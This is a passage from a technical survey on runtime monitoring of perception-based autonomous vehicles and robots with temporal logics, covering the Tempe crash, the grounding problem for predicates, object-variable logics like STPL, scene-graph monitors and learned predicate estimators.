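| Between 5.6 and 1.5 seconds | The object's class changes repeatedly, and the system does not predict that it will cross the car's lane. | 100 to 27 metres |
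| 1.5 seconds | An unmoving object is partly in the lane, and the car can steer around it. | 27 metres |
| 1.2 seconds | A collision with a moving bicycle is imminent. | 21 metres |

If the brakes slow the car by 8 metres per second every second, it needs about 20 metres to stop from this speed. A predicate on the distance to any object in the car's lane would not have depended on how the system classified her. With a 30-metre limit, it would have become false as soon as she was partly in the lane, about 27 metres from the car. That is 7 metres more than the stopping distance, and the car covers 7 metres in 0.4 seconds, so even an immediate automatic reaction would have left very little margin.

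A predicate that included the neighbouring lanes could have failed earlier, but it would also have raised alarms for parked cars and people waiting at the roadside. To tell these apart from someone about to cross, a monitor needs a prediction of how each object will move, and in Tempe that prediction was wrong until 1.2 seconds before impact.

A rule about classification might have given more warning. Hekmatnejad and colleagues propose requiring the system to assign each new object a class within 1 second and then keep it. In Tempe, the system would have violated this rule the first time it changed Herzberg's class after that second. The alarm would have shown that the system's interpretation of the object was unreliable, although it would not have identified her as a pedestrian.

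Any of these alarms would also have needed a system or person to respond to it. *Blind Spot* reports that Uber's developers had disabled the system's emergency steering and braking because these were known to behave erratically. The safety driver was watching a video on a mobile device, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

Uber later told the NTSB that, by its own estimate, its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact (Fortune, 2019). At 4 seconds the car was about 70 metres away, so correct identification then would have left far more room to stop than any rule that applies only to objects already in the lane.

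## Why do perception-based systems often lack the state variables a predicate needs?

In Tempe, the car's software had a position for Elaine Herzberg, though it could not classify her consistently. A system that steers directly from camera images may not compute a position for anyone. Kapoor and colleagues describe a "fundamental mismatch" between the learned vectors such systems use and the state variables that temporal logics refer to.

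The lack of state variables in perception-based systems involves five difficulties, which have different remedies. The controller may never compute the variable. The concept in the rule may have no agreed definition in measurable terms. The list of relevant objects and concepts may be open-ended. The module that engineers add to supply the predicate may fail in the same cases as the system it checks. That module also takes time to run and needs its own calibration.

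### The controller never computes the variable

Conventional driving software detects objects and lane markings and then works out where to drive. In *direct perception*, a neural network maps an image directly to a few numbers that a controller can use, such as the next point to steer towards. The system may never explicitly compute the gap to the vehicle ahead.

The network may still represent the gap in its internal values, and engineers can test this by training a small classifier to read the variable from them. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, did this with a network that Audi had developed to compute a car's next waypoint and orientation. They attached their classifiers to layers close to the output. The classifier for bends in the road was accurate enough to use in a proof about steering, but the one for vehicles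 in neighbouring lanes was about as accurate as a coin toss.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that a network with only a few outputs discards information those outputs don't depend on. A classifier's failure to find the information doesn't prove this, because a better classifier might find it. But if the late layers contain no information about neighbouring traffic, the waypoint can't respond to a car in the next lane.

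The camera image still shows those cars, however. A monitor can run its own detector on the image or use a radar, regardless of what the controller does. Many quantities don't depend on the camera. A robot arm with a learned controller still has angle sensors in its joints, and its gripper can measure how far it is open. "No joint turns faster than 1 radian per second" is an ordinary STL predicate on such a robot, as is a speed limit on a car steered by a neural network.

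Cheng and colleagues also describe a monitor that needs no state variable. They record the lowest and highest values each neuron in a late layer takes on the training data. They then prove properties of the network assuming the values stay within these ranges, and the monitor warns if one does not. Under this assumption, they could show that the network never suggests steering far left when the road bends right, but not that it never suggests going straight on. A warning means only that an image is unusual, so the monitor can miss a car breaking a rule in a scene that looks familiar.

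### The concept has no measurable definition

Some predicates would remain undecided even if a system knew every position, shape and force in a scene, because their terms are not precisely defined. Better sensors cannot solve this problem. The gap between two cars can be calculated directly from the physical state, but deciding whether a robot is "holding" a cup or has "spilled" its contents also requires a definition of those words. The definitions must settle whether a robot is holding a cup that is jammed between its gripper and the table, and whether a single drop running down the side counts as a spill.

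"Pedestrian" is the standard example of a concept that is hard to define precisely. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a white paper by engineers from the aviation, rail and car industries, starts from the dictionary definition, "a person going on foot". This excludes people in wheelchairs, so the paper replaces "pedestrian" with "person". The dictionary explains "person" by "human", which is no easier to find in an image. Delseny and colleagues note that every non-mathematical definition has this weakness, because it relies on other words that need defining. The problem matters most where machine learning is most useful, because there the concept in the rule is very far from the data the system receives.

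Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, show that formal notation does not help. They write a condition for a standing pedestrian in first-order logic, roughly as follows:

∃ l, l′, a, a′, t, h: Leg(l) ∧ Leg(l′) ∧ Arm(a) ∧ Arm(a′) ∧ Torso(t) ∧ Head(h) ∧ Connected(l, l′, a, a′, t, h) ∧ l ≠ l′ ∧ a ≠ a′

In words, the object has two different legs, two different arms, a torso and a head, properly connected. To check this against an image, a program has to know which pixels form each part. The formula specifies precisely how the parts fit together, but "leg", "arm", "torso" and "head" have no complete definition in terms of pixels either. Salay and Czarnecki call this the *grounding problem*.

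They propose a description closer to the data, such as a wire-frame model of a body that a program can fit to an image. Inspecting such a model shows roughly what it allows. But the version they cite still learns part of its content from examples, so it leaves less undefined but not nothing.

#### Partial definitions

A partial definition can still be useful to a monitor. Salay and Czarnecki distinguish a *sufficient* condition, which guarantees that something is a pedestrian, from a *necessary* one, which every pedestrian meets. For example, the formula above plus a standing posture is a sufficient condition, but it misses a person in a wheelchair or one whose head is out of sight. Their example of a necessary condition is a height of less than 8 feet (about 2.4 metres).

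A monitor could report "pedestrian" when the sufficient condition holds, "not a pedestrian" when the necessary one fails, and "undecided" otherwise. Most objects on a street would be undecided, including dogs, bins and parked motorcycles. Salay and Czarnecki acknowledge that even the two definite answers are only very likely to be right. For example, a shop-window mannequin has two arms, two legs, a torso and a head, so the monitor could wrongly report it as a pedestrian.

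*Invariance* conditions can be checked without defining what a pedestrian is. For example, if a detector reports a pedestrian, it should still do so when the whole image shifts by one pixel. Seshia's lecture slides on specifications for machine learning list invariance among the properties that engineers can state for a single learned component. *Deep Learning & Software Engineering* (2020), a research agenda, accepts that a complete specification of a learned model is out of reach and recommends stating conditions that are necessary for correctness. Checking these conditions can reveal inconsistent answers but can't show that the answers are right, since a detector that never reports a pedestrian would also pass the shift test.

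#### Examples and networks in place of a definition

Engineers use machine learning for perception tasks because they can supply examples but not a definition. Salay and Czarnecki object that a training set can't replace a specification, because it covers only finitely many cases and a specification covers every possible input. They estimate that a component without a specification loses about half of the verification and testing methods in ISO 26262, the main safety standard for car electronics, weighting each method by how strongly the standard recommends it. Delseny and colleagues treat the dataset as part of the specification, and say it may sometimes be the only way to specify what the system should do. They conclude that the data must then meet the same quality requirements as any other specification, such as correctness and completeness. They also concede that nobody can guarantee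 in advance that a set of images from an open environment is representative.

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) proposes using a second network to define what counts as a stop sign. One network drives the car from camera images, and the other is trained only to recognise stop signs. A rule about stop signs then becomes a simple constraint on the two networks' outputs, which a program can check. Regulators might issue official reference networks. The rule applies whenever the second network classifies something as a stop sign, so it does not cover signs that this network misses.

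Cheng and colleagues, who use a classifier for road bends for the same purpose, calculate the effect of such misses. Suppose the road bends right in 20% of images and the classifier misses one bend in 20. The missed bends make up 1% of all images, so the proof about steering holds with a probability of 99%. But that 99% includes all the images of straight road, where the rule requires nothing. The proof doesn't cover 5% of the images with a bend.

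In *CAMUS*, Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019) explain that a program checking whether a car detects and avoids all pedestrians must know whether an image contains pedestrians, and where. They argue that anyone who could extract this from every image without error would already have solved the original problem of building a safe self-driving car. This goes a little too far, because a car that locates every pedestrian perfectly can still drive badly. But the argument holds for perception, because a monitor with a perfect pedestrian predicate would contain a perfect pedestrian detector, and the engineers would install that detector in the car. An imperfect monitor can still be useful if its errors occur in different cases from the car's.

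### Rules for the whole system

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, respond by changing the task. They agree that a specification for a module that distinguishes humans from other objects may be impossible to write, and think it may also be unnecessary. Engineers can specify the behaviour of the whole vehicle instead, for example that it keeps a minimum distance from any object while moving. The rule mentions no learned component and does not depend on what a pedestrian is. In STL it is one line, which Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023), in *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour*, write as

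G[0,∞) dist(vehicle, obstacle) ≥ d_min

Some rules for a whole vehicle are harder to state. Sogokon and colleagues describe a German traffic rule under which a driver who moves left to overtake must not endanger anyone following. The researchers who formalised it had to decide what "endangered" means. Mobileye similarly had to interpret the "reasonable care" that the law expects of drivers, and did so by mathematically defining notions such as a safe distance. Critics objected that the resulting rules ensure that the car does not cause an accident, when the aim should be to avoid accidents altogether. Engineers can always choose a definition, but others may reasonably dispute it.

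*VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) presents a software toolkit that applies temporal-logic rules to whole systems in simulation. In one test, a car had to steer around a broken-down vehicle behind traffic cones. A neural network estimated the distance to the cones from camera images, and the car began to change lanes when the estimate fell below 15 metres. The rule required the car to keep a minimum distance from the cones and change lanes without overshooting. The toolkit varied the positions and orientations of all objects, the colour of the broken-down vehicle, and the car's speed and reaction time. It used the rule's robustness to guide the search towards violations.

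It found that the network failed to detect the cones when the vehicle behind them was orange, so the car changed lanes too late and crashed. The detection failure did not affect the monitor, because the monitor evaluated trajectories from the simulator, which has the exact position of every object. The simulator also determines what counts as a cone, since a cone is any object the program placed as one.

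This makes simulation a good place to find faults before release. On the road, however, no simulator reports the true distance, so the vehicle has to estimate it through perception. Seshia and colleagues note that the minimum-distance rule implies that the vehicle has sensors to check that it is keeping the rule.

### The simulator as the definition

Girard-Satabin and colleagues want to prove that a network is correct on every image a simulator can generate, where Dreossi and colleagues search for failures among a sample. Write s for the simulator's settings, such as the number and positions of pedestrians, and g(s) for the image it produces. A perception network p works perfectly if it recovers the settings from every image:

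p(g(s)) = s for all s

In this simulator, the settings define what counts as a pedestrian. A second component can then choose the driving action from the settings the perception network recovers. Engineers would need to prove the perception network correct only once, and could check the second component separately against each country's traffic rules.

The demonstration is very small. The simulator is a short script that draws one-pixel-wide obstacles on a black-and-white image, and the network must output "change direction" if any obstacle is in the bottom half. Even a 9 × 9 image allows 2⁸¹ pictures, about 2.4 × 10²⁴, so a proof would cover far more cases than any test could. But Girard-Satabin and colleagues left the experimental results to a later version of the paper. They also point out that an obstacle in this example has an exact definition anyway. Their software translated neural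 networks into logical formulas but could not yet translate a simulator. For realistic images, the proof would also not cover pedestrians who look different from the simulated ones.

### The list of relevant things is open

A robot's engineers may build a classifier for "holding" and later need a rule about "dropping". Kapoor and colleagues point out that the engineers may then have to extend the perception software again. To find out how serious this problem is for a given robot, its engineers can list their existing predicates and count how many new rules or incident reports involve one that isn't on the list.

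According to Sogokon and colleagues, the UK Rules of the Air run to about 15,000 words, and formalising all of them would be impractical. The researchers who attempted it formalised three short passages. One of these concerns aircraft "in the vicinity of an aerodrome", a concept that also has to be defined.

Seshia and colleagues go further, writing that for a car in rush-hour traffic it may be impossible even to list all the variables of the environment. They are discussing proofs made in advance, which need a model of everything that could affect the car. A monitor needs much less. The colour of the broken-down vehicle determined whether the simulated car crashed, but the rule concerned only distances and the car's own path, so the monitor did not need a variable for colour. Being unable to list every variable matters for a monitor in two cases. The rule may refer to an open category, as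 in "do not damage anything valuable", or the sensors' errors may depend on conditions that nobody thought to record.

Engineers can often avoid an open category by choosing a broader one that is easier to measure. For example, "any object" needs no list of classes, but the monitor then also raises alarms about drifting leaves and plastic bags.

### The added module fails in the same cases

If the car behind the orange vehicle had carried a runtime monitor that took its distances from the same neural network, the monitor would also have missed the cones and reported no violation. A second network trained on similar images might well have missed them too. Safety engineers call these shared failures *common mode faults*.

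Suppose the car's detector and the monitor's detector each miss an obstacle in 1 scene out of 100. Both fail together in 1 scene out of 10,000 if the misses are independent, but in 1 out of 100 if they always fail in the same scenes, in which case the monitor catches none of the car's misses. Engineers can't tell these cases apart from each detector's accuracy alone, so they have to run both on the same labelled scenes and count the joint misses. To be 95% confident that the joint rate is below 1 in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 independent scenes with no joint misses, and the result would hold only for the conditions in which they recorded those scenes.

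Delseny and colleagues list ways to make two learned components differ, including separate training data and different types of model, sensor and hardware. Each protects against only some faults. Separate training data may help if the first set contained wrong labels, but not if the obstacle is invisible to the camera. Delseny and colleagues consider it hard to demonstrate that two learned components fail independently. Writing the second component by hand is not an easy alternative, because engineers generally use machine learning where no conventional program performs as well.

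A conventional program can be good enough if its task is made easier. Salay and Czarnecki describe a *safety envelope*, in which a separately programmed component enforces a simpler and stricter requirement. To avoid obstacles, this component may only need to tell objects from empty space, without recognising pedestrians. A learned detector can still make the driving smoother, but safety no longer depends on it. Lidar or radar suits this arrangement because it measures range without first classifying the object, and an orange background would not disrupt the measurement.

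Independent sensors can still share some causes of failure, such as heavy fog, which degrades both cameras and lidar. The simpler rule also uses less information. In Tempe, it would have raised the alarm late because it had no way of predicting that a person beside the lane was about to enter it.

### The added module costs time and calibration

Evaluating a formula like the gap rule can take less than a microsecond per sample, but a neural network that processes images typically takes thousands of times as long. If the network takes 50 milliseconds, a car at 20 metres per second travels 1 metre before the monitor can evaluate the predicate. Whether this delay matters depends on the deadline in the rule, and engineers can measure the delay on the hardware they plan to use.

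Calibration may be the larger part of the work. One set of recordings can be used for several predicates, but someone has to label it separately for each one. 99% coverage requires at least 99 held-out cases per predicate, so ten predicates need at least 990 labels. The errors also add up, so if each of ten predicates is right with 99% probability, the guaranteed probability that all ten are right at once may be as low as 90%. A new camera or a different kitchen can require collecting the data again.

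Kapoor and colleagues describe such modules as often computationally demanding and brittle. The computation required depends on the predicate. A network that recognises a closed door in a fixed camera view may be small and easy to calibrate, while one that recognises "holding" for any object in any home is larger and harder to calibrate.

### When two situations look the same

A robot's gripper has one finger on each side of a cup on a table, and a single camera views the scene from the left. In one case, both fingers press against the cup. In another, the left finger touches it but the right finger stops a millimetre short. The cup hides the right finger from the camera, so the two images are identical, even though "the gripper is holding the cup" is true only in the first case.

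A monitor that sees only these images must be wrong in one of the scenes if it answers yes or no. The argument applies to any sensor and any length of recording. Let o(s) be the observation that state s produces. Take two histories, s₀, …, sₖ and s′₀, …, s′ₖ, with

o(sᵢ) = o(s′ᵢ) for every step i from 0 to k

and suppose the predicate is true at sₖ and false at s′ₖ. The monitor's answer is a function of the observations. The observations are the same, so the answer is the same, and it can be correct for only one history.

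This is true however the monitor computes its answer, so a larger network or more training images can't help. Guessing at random doesn't help either. If the monitor answers "holding" with probability q, it is wrong with probability 1 − q in the first scene and q in the second, so the two error probabilities always add up to 1. If the robot holds the cup in 95% of such scenes, a monitor that always answers "holding" is still right 95% of the time, but it misses every case in which the cup is loose.

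Noise makes real images rarely identical, and a faint shadow might reveal the right finger, so the limit is a matter of degree. Each scene produces a distribution of possible images, and the total variation distance between the two distributions measures how well any method could tell the scenes apart. The probabilities of mistaking each scene for the other add up to at least 1 minus this distance. If the distance is 0.1, they add up to at least 0.9, so no method can do much better than guessing, for which the sum is 1.

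The same limit applies to the condition p(g(s)) = s in *CAMUS*. If two settings of the simulator produce the same image, no network can recover both. Girard-Satabin and colleagues reply that settings can share an image if the network's answer may be off by a small tolerance ε. But any two settings that share an image must then lie within 2ε of each other. A scene with a pedestrian completely hidden behind a lorry produces the same image as that scene without the pedestrian, and no reasonable tolerance covers the difference. In the cup example, a tolerance of half a millimetre satisfies the condition, but the predicate still changes from true to false.

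#### Ways to tell them apart

A monitor can always return "undecided", as Bollig requires when both possibilities fit the observations. To return a definite verdict, it needs an observation that differs between the two scenes. A camera on the other side would show the gap, but the gripper itself may provide a better observation. Suppose the engineers define "holding" as both fingers pressing on the cup with at least 5 newtons. If the weaker finger reads 12 newtons in the first scene and 0 in the second, the predicate has a margin of 7 in the first and −5 in the second. The weaker finger's force is a clean state variable, even if a neural network controls the arm. It doesn't show whether the object between the fingers is the cup or a bottle of the same width, so the monitor may still need the camera to identify the object.

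Later observations can also distinguish the histories. When the arm rises, a cup in its grip rises with it and a loose one stays behind. In one of Bollig's example systems, a visible signal always appears two steps after a hidden error. In another, the signal is certain to appear but can take arbitrarily long. An observer eventually learns of the error in both systems, but only in the first can it raise an alarm by a fixed deadline. For the rule "do not lift the cup until the gripper is holding it", evidence from the lift comes too late. The robot could tug the cup gently first, but then it has to act to find out whether its next action is allowed.

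### What better engineering can and cannot change

A monitor with a perfect record of the physical state and unlimited computing power would have every physical variable that the controller never computed, and the computing demands of the added module would no longer matter. Shared failures would also disappear for any predicate with an exact definition. These three problems are engineering problems that more sensors, faster hardware and more test data reduce, although the evidence that two learned detectors fail independently will always be statistical.

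The definition would still be missing. Engineers can define "holding" as a force of 5 newtons, and the monitor can then check for that force very reliably, but it can't check whether the definition matches what they meant. For "pedestrian", they have no complete definition to choose. The open list of cases is a problem in principle only when the rule itself refers to an open category. If the rule is about the distance to any object, the problem is how well the sensors perform in conditions nobody foresaw.

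When different states produce indistinguishable observations, no algorithm can tell the states apart from those observations, but a different sensor may provide the missing information. A monitor that uses one camera to observe the cup must therefore leave some cases undecided or get some of them wrong.

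## Can a logic refer to detected objects instead of fixed state variables?

Many vehicles that never compute a fixed set of state variables still run an object detector. For each camera frame, the detector outputs a list of objects, each with a class such as "car" or "cyclist", a confidence between 0 and 1, and a bounding box (a rectangle around the object in the image). A tracker then gives each object an identification number so that other software can follow it from frame to frame.

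STL formulas can't easily use a detector's list of objects, because they refer to signals named in advance. Hekmatnejad and colleagues print a detector's output for six consecutive frames from the KITTI dataset, which contain 4, 3, 3, 5, 2 and 3 objects. Engineers could reserve signals for "class of object 1", "confidence of object 1" and so on, but as Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021) point out in *PerceMon*, this works only for a fixed number of objects. With signals for four objects, a monitor would ignore the fifth object in the fourth frame.

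Several logics replace the named signals with variables that stand for objects. Dokhanchi and colleagues introduced the first, Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL), in 2018. The tool PerceMon checks formulas written in an extension of TQTL that adds operations on image regions. Hekmatnejad and colleagues published Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL) in 2022, with a journal version in 2024. STPL covers regions in both images and three-dimensional space.

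### Object variables and frozen frames

The formula ∀a φ is true in a frame if φ is true for every object a in that frame, and ∃a φ is true if φ is true for at least one. A frame contains finitely many objects, so the monitor can check them one by one, and whoever writes the formula doesn't need to know how many there will be. In φ, C(a) is the object's class and P(a) is the detector's confidence in that class.

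Many useful rules compare an object with itself at an earlier time, which plain STL can't do. These logics include a *freeze* operator for this purpose. The notation ∀a@x means "for every object a in the current frame, and call this frame x". Later mentions of a refer to the class, confidence and box that a had in frame x. A second variable, b, can range over the objects in a later frame, and b = a means that both have the same identification number. One of Hekmatnejad and colleagues' rules uses this comparison to require that an object's confidence not fall by more than 10% within two seconds, unless the camera's frame rate has dropped.

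Monitoring is PSPACE-hard when formulas can freeze frames without restriction. Hekmatnejad and colleagues' tool therefore focuses on formulas whose frozen frames don't depend on one another. The computing time for these formulas grows polynomially with the length of the recording.

### The cyclist rule, worked by hand

Suppose that whenever the detector reports a cyclist with confidence above 0.7, it must still report the same object as a cyclist with confidence above 0.6 in each of the next 5 frames. If f is the number of the current frame, the rule is

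G ∀a@x ( C(a) = cyclist ∧ P(a) > 0.7 → G ( 1 ≤ f − x ≤ 5 → ∃b ( b = a ∧ C(b) = cyclist ∧ P(b) > 0.6 ) ) )

The table shows invented detections of one object. The last two columns show whether each frame meets the rule above and a relaxed version explained below.

| Frame | Class | Confidence | Centre of box, in pixels | Original rule | Relaxed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | cyclist | 0.74 | (500, 240) | applies from here | applies from here |
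| 1 | cyclist | 0.68 | (508, 242) | met | met |
| 2 | cyclist | 0.65 | (516, 245) | met | met |
| 3 | pedestrian | 0.66 | (524, 247) | broken | met |
| 4 | cyclist | 0.63 | (532, 249) | met | met |
| 5 | cyclist | 0.69 | (540, 252) | met | met |

Only frame 0 has a confidence above 0.7, so the monitor freezes that frame and checks the next five against it. In frame 3 the object has the right number and high enough confidence but the wrong class. Later frames cannot change this result, so the monitor can report a violation immediately.

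An engineer may consider one such frame harmless, since the car would avoid a pedestrian in the same place anyway. The relaxed rule also accepts any pedestrian with confidence above 0.6 whose box has its centre less than 40 pixels from the cyclist's position in frame 0. The part after "∃b" becomes

( b = a ∧ C(b) = cyclist ∧ P(b) > 0.6 ) ∨ ( C(b) = pedestrian ∧ P(b) > 0.6 ∧ dist(a, b) < 40 )

In frame 3 the object is √(24² + 7²) = 25 pixels from its frozen position, so the detections satisfy the relaxed rule. The second half of the formula doesn't require b = a, so the rule can still hold if the tracker assigns the object a new number when its class changes.

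The relaxed rule has its own faults. If the class had changed in frame 5 instead, the object would have been 42 pixels from its frozen position and the detections would have broken the rule, even though the error was no worse. The 40-pixel limit also spans a greater distance on the road when the object is farther away. For a camera with a focal length of 720 pixels, it spans about half a metre at a distance of 10 metres and almost 3 metres at 50. If the detector stopped reporting the cyclist while someone else walked past nearby, the rule would accept that person instead.

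The choice of rule matters a lot with real detections, as the six KITTI frames show. The detections come from SqueezeDet, a detector published in 2017. In the first frame, it reported a cyclist with confidence 0.75. Over the next five frames, it labeled the object with the same number a cyclist at 0.57, a pedestrian at 0.65, a cyclist at 0.59, a pedestrian at 0.80 and a cyclist at 0.62. The object breaks the original rule in four of those five frames. It breaks the relaxed rule only in the first of the five, where the confidence is too low and there is no pedestrian nearby.

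Not all of these violations are classification errors. The pedestrian at 0.80 has almost the same box as a different object had one frame earlier, so the identification number seems to have passed from one detection to another. Hekmatnejad and colleagues assume that a tracker assigns numbers correctly, and note that their example breaks this assumption. They suggest that instead of using the numbers, a formula can match objects of the same class whose boxes overlap between frames. This requires a longer formula and a high enough frame rate, and it can't follow an object whose class changes.

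### Boxes as regions

TQTL can use the coordinates of a box but can't treat the box as a set of points. The later logics can, so they can take the intersection, union or complement of boxes, measure the area of the result and test whether it is empty. For example, a rule can require a car's boxes in successive frames to overlap by at least 10%, which checks that the frame rate is high enough and that detections don't jump across the image.

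STPL also applies temporal operators to the regions themselves. "Spatial always" intersects an object's boxes over a period, leaving the points that every box covers. "Spatial eventually" takes their union, which contains every point that at least one box covers. The order of the operators matters. "At every moment, the box contains some point" is true of any object that the detector keeps reporting, but "some point lies in the box at every moment" is false if the object moves so far that its first and last boxes don't overlap.

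STPL gives only true or false, so it lacks STL's robustness values and the guarantee that small errors change them only slightly. A margin would be easy to define for a distance or a confidence, but it is unclear how to define one for an object's class, for example when a formula requires a cyclist and the detector reports a pedestrian.

### What the monitors found, and how fast

Balakrishnan and colleagues connected PerceMon to CARLA, with the YOLO detector and the DeepSORT tracker processing the camera images. In one scene, a cyclist crosses a poorly lit road after sunset. In the other, a partly hidden pedestrian suddenly steps into the road. They used two rules:

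- An object detected with confidence above 0.8, away from the edges of the image, must have been present in the previous frame with confidence above 0.7.
- Each object's box must overlap its box in the previous frame by at least 30%.

They report how long the monitor took but not how many violations it found. With an average of 2 objects per frame, each rule took about 7 microseconds per frame. With 10 objects, the first rule took 0.54 milliseconds and the second took 0.63. These times exclude the detector and tracker, but they are much shorter than the time between frames at ordinary camera frame rates.

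The rules themselves are less convincing. The first looks backwards from objects in the current frame, so it raises no alarm when an object disappears, only if the object later returns. It can also raise a false alarm when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van and the detector recognises them at once. The second rule, as printed, contains the condition

∃b ( b = a → the boxes overlap by at least 30% )

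evaluated in the previous frame. Any *other* object in the previous frame makes "b = a" false and so satisfies this condition. As soon as that frame contains two objects, the rule can't fail. Replacing "∃b" with "∀b" would fix it. Quantifiers can make formulas even easier to misread than the ones Siu and colleagues tested.

Hekmatnejad and colleagues applied STPL to recordings. In one test, they treated human annotations as if they were a detector's output. One rule said that if an object suddenly disappears away from the edges of the image, another object must have hidden it. They used this rule to check the label "largely occluded" in KITTI's tracking data and found inconsistencies in 17 of the 21 sequences. In one sequence of 390 images, the tool flagged three cars in less than 2 seconds. An inconsistency isn't always a labelling error, since an unlabelled tree or wall could hide a car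 too. But the check gives annotators a short list of images to re-examine, without requiring a second, more accurate set of labels.

They measured running times on Berkeley DeepDrive, another driving dataset, with an Intel Core i7-8550U processor. The frames contained up to 24 objects.

| Rule | Object variables | 25 frames | 200 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every object stays inside a given rectangle | 1 | 0.002 s | 0.008 s |
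| Some object moves right in the next frame | 2 | 0.13 s | 11.3 s |
| Every object keeps exactly the same box | 2 | 1.25 s | 63.5 s |
| An object that vanishes mid-image was hidden by another | 3 | 2.23 s | 46.9 s |

The monitor may have to try every combination of objects. With 20 objects, three variables allow 20³ = 8,000 combinations, and doubling the number of objects multiplies this by eight. In a test with artificial data, going from 20 to 40 objects increased the time for the last rule from 2.4 to 20 seconds. Long recordings also increase computing time when a rule freezes each frame in turn and compares it with all later ones. A rule that covers only the next few frames avoids this, and Hekmatnejad and colleagues consider such rules practical to monitor during operation.

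A search of a large archive can start with a simpler language that narrows down the material. *Querying Perception Streams with Spatial Regular Expressions* (2024) discusses spatial regular expressions, which describe patterns across successive frames. According to Hekmatnejad and colleagues, the version they examined omits object variables for speed but could quickly find the passages worth checking with STPL.

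### Scene graphs

Traffic rules often concern relations that bounding boxes don't show, such as which lane a stop sign controls. Sun and colleagues encoded Chinese traffic laws in STL, but assumed they were given a true-or-false variable for whether another vehicle has priority. A *scene graph* supplies the information needed to work out priority. Its nodes represent things such as vehicles, lanes and junctions, and its labelled edges represent relations such as "is in" or "too close to". To find out whether a car is at a junction, the monitor follows the "is in" edges from the car to its lane, then to the road and then to the junction.

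*Specifying and Monitoring Safe Driving Properties with Scene Graphs* (Toledo, Woodlief and colleagues, 2023) introduced a monitor that queries each scene graph for true-or-false propositions and combines them in a version of linear temporal logic for finite traces. However, a proposition such as "the car is too close to some vehicle" does not record which vehicle. If the car is too close to a van in one frame and, after changing lanes, too close to a different vehicle in the next, the monitor can wrongly report that it has been following one vehicle too closely.

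Woodlief, Toledo and colleagues address this in *Scene Flow Specifications* (2025) with variables that keep referring to the same vehicle over time, much as "b = a" does in the cyclist rule. They examined all 207 sections of Virginia's driving code and found 114 that apply to autonomous vehicles. The earlier method could express 87 of these, and theirs can express 110. They then monitored three research driving systems in 30 CARLA tests and counted 34 failures to yield to a vehicle that had reached a junction first. The developers had not designed the systems for this rule, since CARLA's scoring did not include it.

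Other results depended on the researchers' choice of thresholds. Every vehicle passed cyclists at the required distance, so the researchers raised the minimum to 7 metres between centres to produce some violations. The monitor can also apply a rule in cases the law exempts. In one scenario, an ambulance drove through a junction before a car that had arrived earlier. The monitor correctly found that the car had yielded to an emergency vehicle, but it also recorded a violation by the ambulance for ignoring the order of arrival.

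When the monitor evaluated all rules in parallel, it reached a verdict within the required 0.5 seconds for 99.63% of frames, but the slowest frame took 13.46 seconds. Woodlief and colleagues call the method suitable for runtime monitoring. That seems right for recording violations across a fleet, but computing time grows with the number of objects, so the longest delays are likely in crowded scenes, where a car may most need a prompt warning. The figures also exclude the time needed to build the graphs, which came from simulation, so the tests don't show how the monitor would cope with a detector's errors.

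More recent work mostly uses scene graphs for tasks other than monitoring. *STADA* (2026) generates simulated tests from scene-graph rules, and *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets* (2026) searches driving recordings for particular situations. *Abstract Scene Graphs* (2025), which does address monitoring, represents the rule as a graph to compare with the current scene, but leaves a comparison method suited to runtime use for future work.

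### Objects that the detector never reports

These logics can reveal errors without ground truth, because when a detector's outputs contradict each other, at least one must be wrong. This makes them well suited to failures like the one in Tempe, where the software kept changing its classification. But "cyclist" in a formula means whatever the detector labels a cyclist, so grounding the term still depends on the detector.

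If the detector never reports the cyclist, the rule is true because there is no object a to which it could apply. An empty frame satisfies every rule that begins "for every object". The monitor also reports no violation if the detector calls the cyclist a pedestrian in all six frames with high confidence, because that output is consistent. Hekmatnejad and colleagues assume for most of their rules that the "object detector always detects objects", which excludes missed detections, the most dangerous failure.

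Rules about continuity can catch some missed detections, provided the detector reports the object at least once. The cyclist rule does so because "∃b" requires the object to appear in each of the next five frames. If the rule only required every later object with the same number to be a cyclist, a cyclist who vanished after frame 0 would satisfy it. The "∃b" version raises false alarms when cyclists ride out of view, so it needs an exception near the edges of the image.

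A monitor can also detect a missed object after the fact. Hekmatnejad and colleagues describe two consecutive frames from nuScenes, a dataset with camera and lidar recordings. In the first frame, a car is visible in the camera image, but it has no lidar points and is missing from the annotations. The annotations for the second frame include it. Their rule requires any nearby car approaching the vehicle to have been present, and farther away, in the previous frame. The second frame breaks this rule, so the monitor detects the omission one frame late.

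Comparing sensors can reveal an object that was never detected. Another of their rules requires the box around each detected car in the neighbouring lane to contain lidar points unless another car hides the car, which can expose empty boxes. To find missed objects, an engineer could reverse the rule and require every cluster of lidar points above the road surface to lie inside a detected box. The monitor would then quantify over clusters, so a cyclist whom the camera's detector never reported would still trigger an alarm if the lidar registered them. The monitor would miss anyone beyond the lidar's range.

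## Can a neural network estimate predicate values from images?

Engineers can train a neural network to estimate each predicate's value directly from images, without a list of detected objects. For the predicate "the gap is at least 10 metres", the network receives a few camera frames and outputs an estimate of gap − 10, such as −1.2. The predicates still refer to physical quantities, so ordinary STL formulas apply, but the monitor needs a margin for the network's estimation errors.

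### From one fixed rule to many

Early monitors of this kind learned one rule each. In *Neural Predictive Monitoring under Partial Observability*, Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti (2021) trained networks to predict from incomplete, noisy readings whether a system would enter an unsafe region within a set time. One version classified the readings directly, while another first reconstructed the states and then classified those. The researchers tested the monitors on six simulated systems, including a helicopter model with 28 state variables, where the monitor received only the altitude.

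The two-step version was usually slightly more accurate, for example 98.4% against 96.3% on an inverted pendulum. It also needed to reject fewer predictions as unreliable (10% against 27% on the pendulum) to catch about nine in ten of its errors. Cairoli and colleagues attribute its advantage to the true states it used in training. The readings were short lists of numbers, not images, and a new unsafe region required retraining.

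Hoxha and colleagues want an image-based monitor that engineers can train once and use for many rules. They compare two designs, both with formulas about the past.

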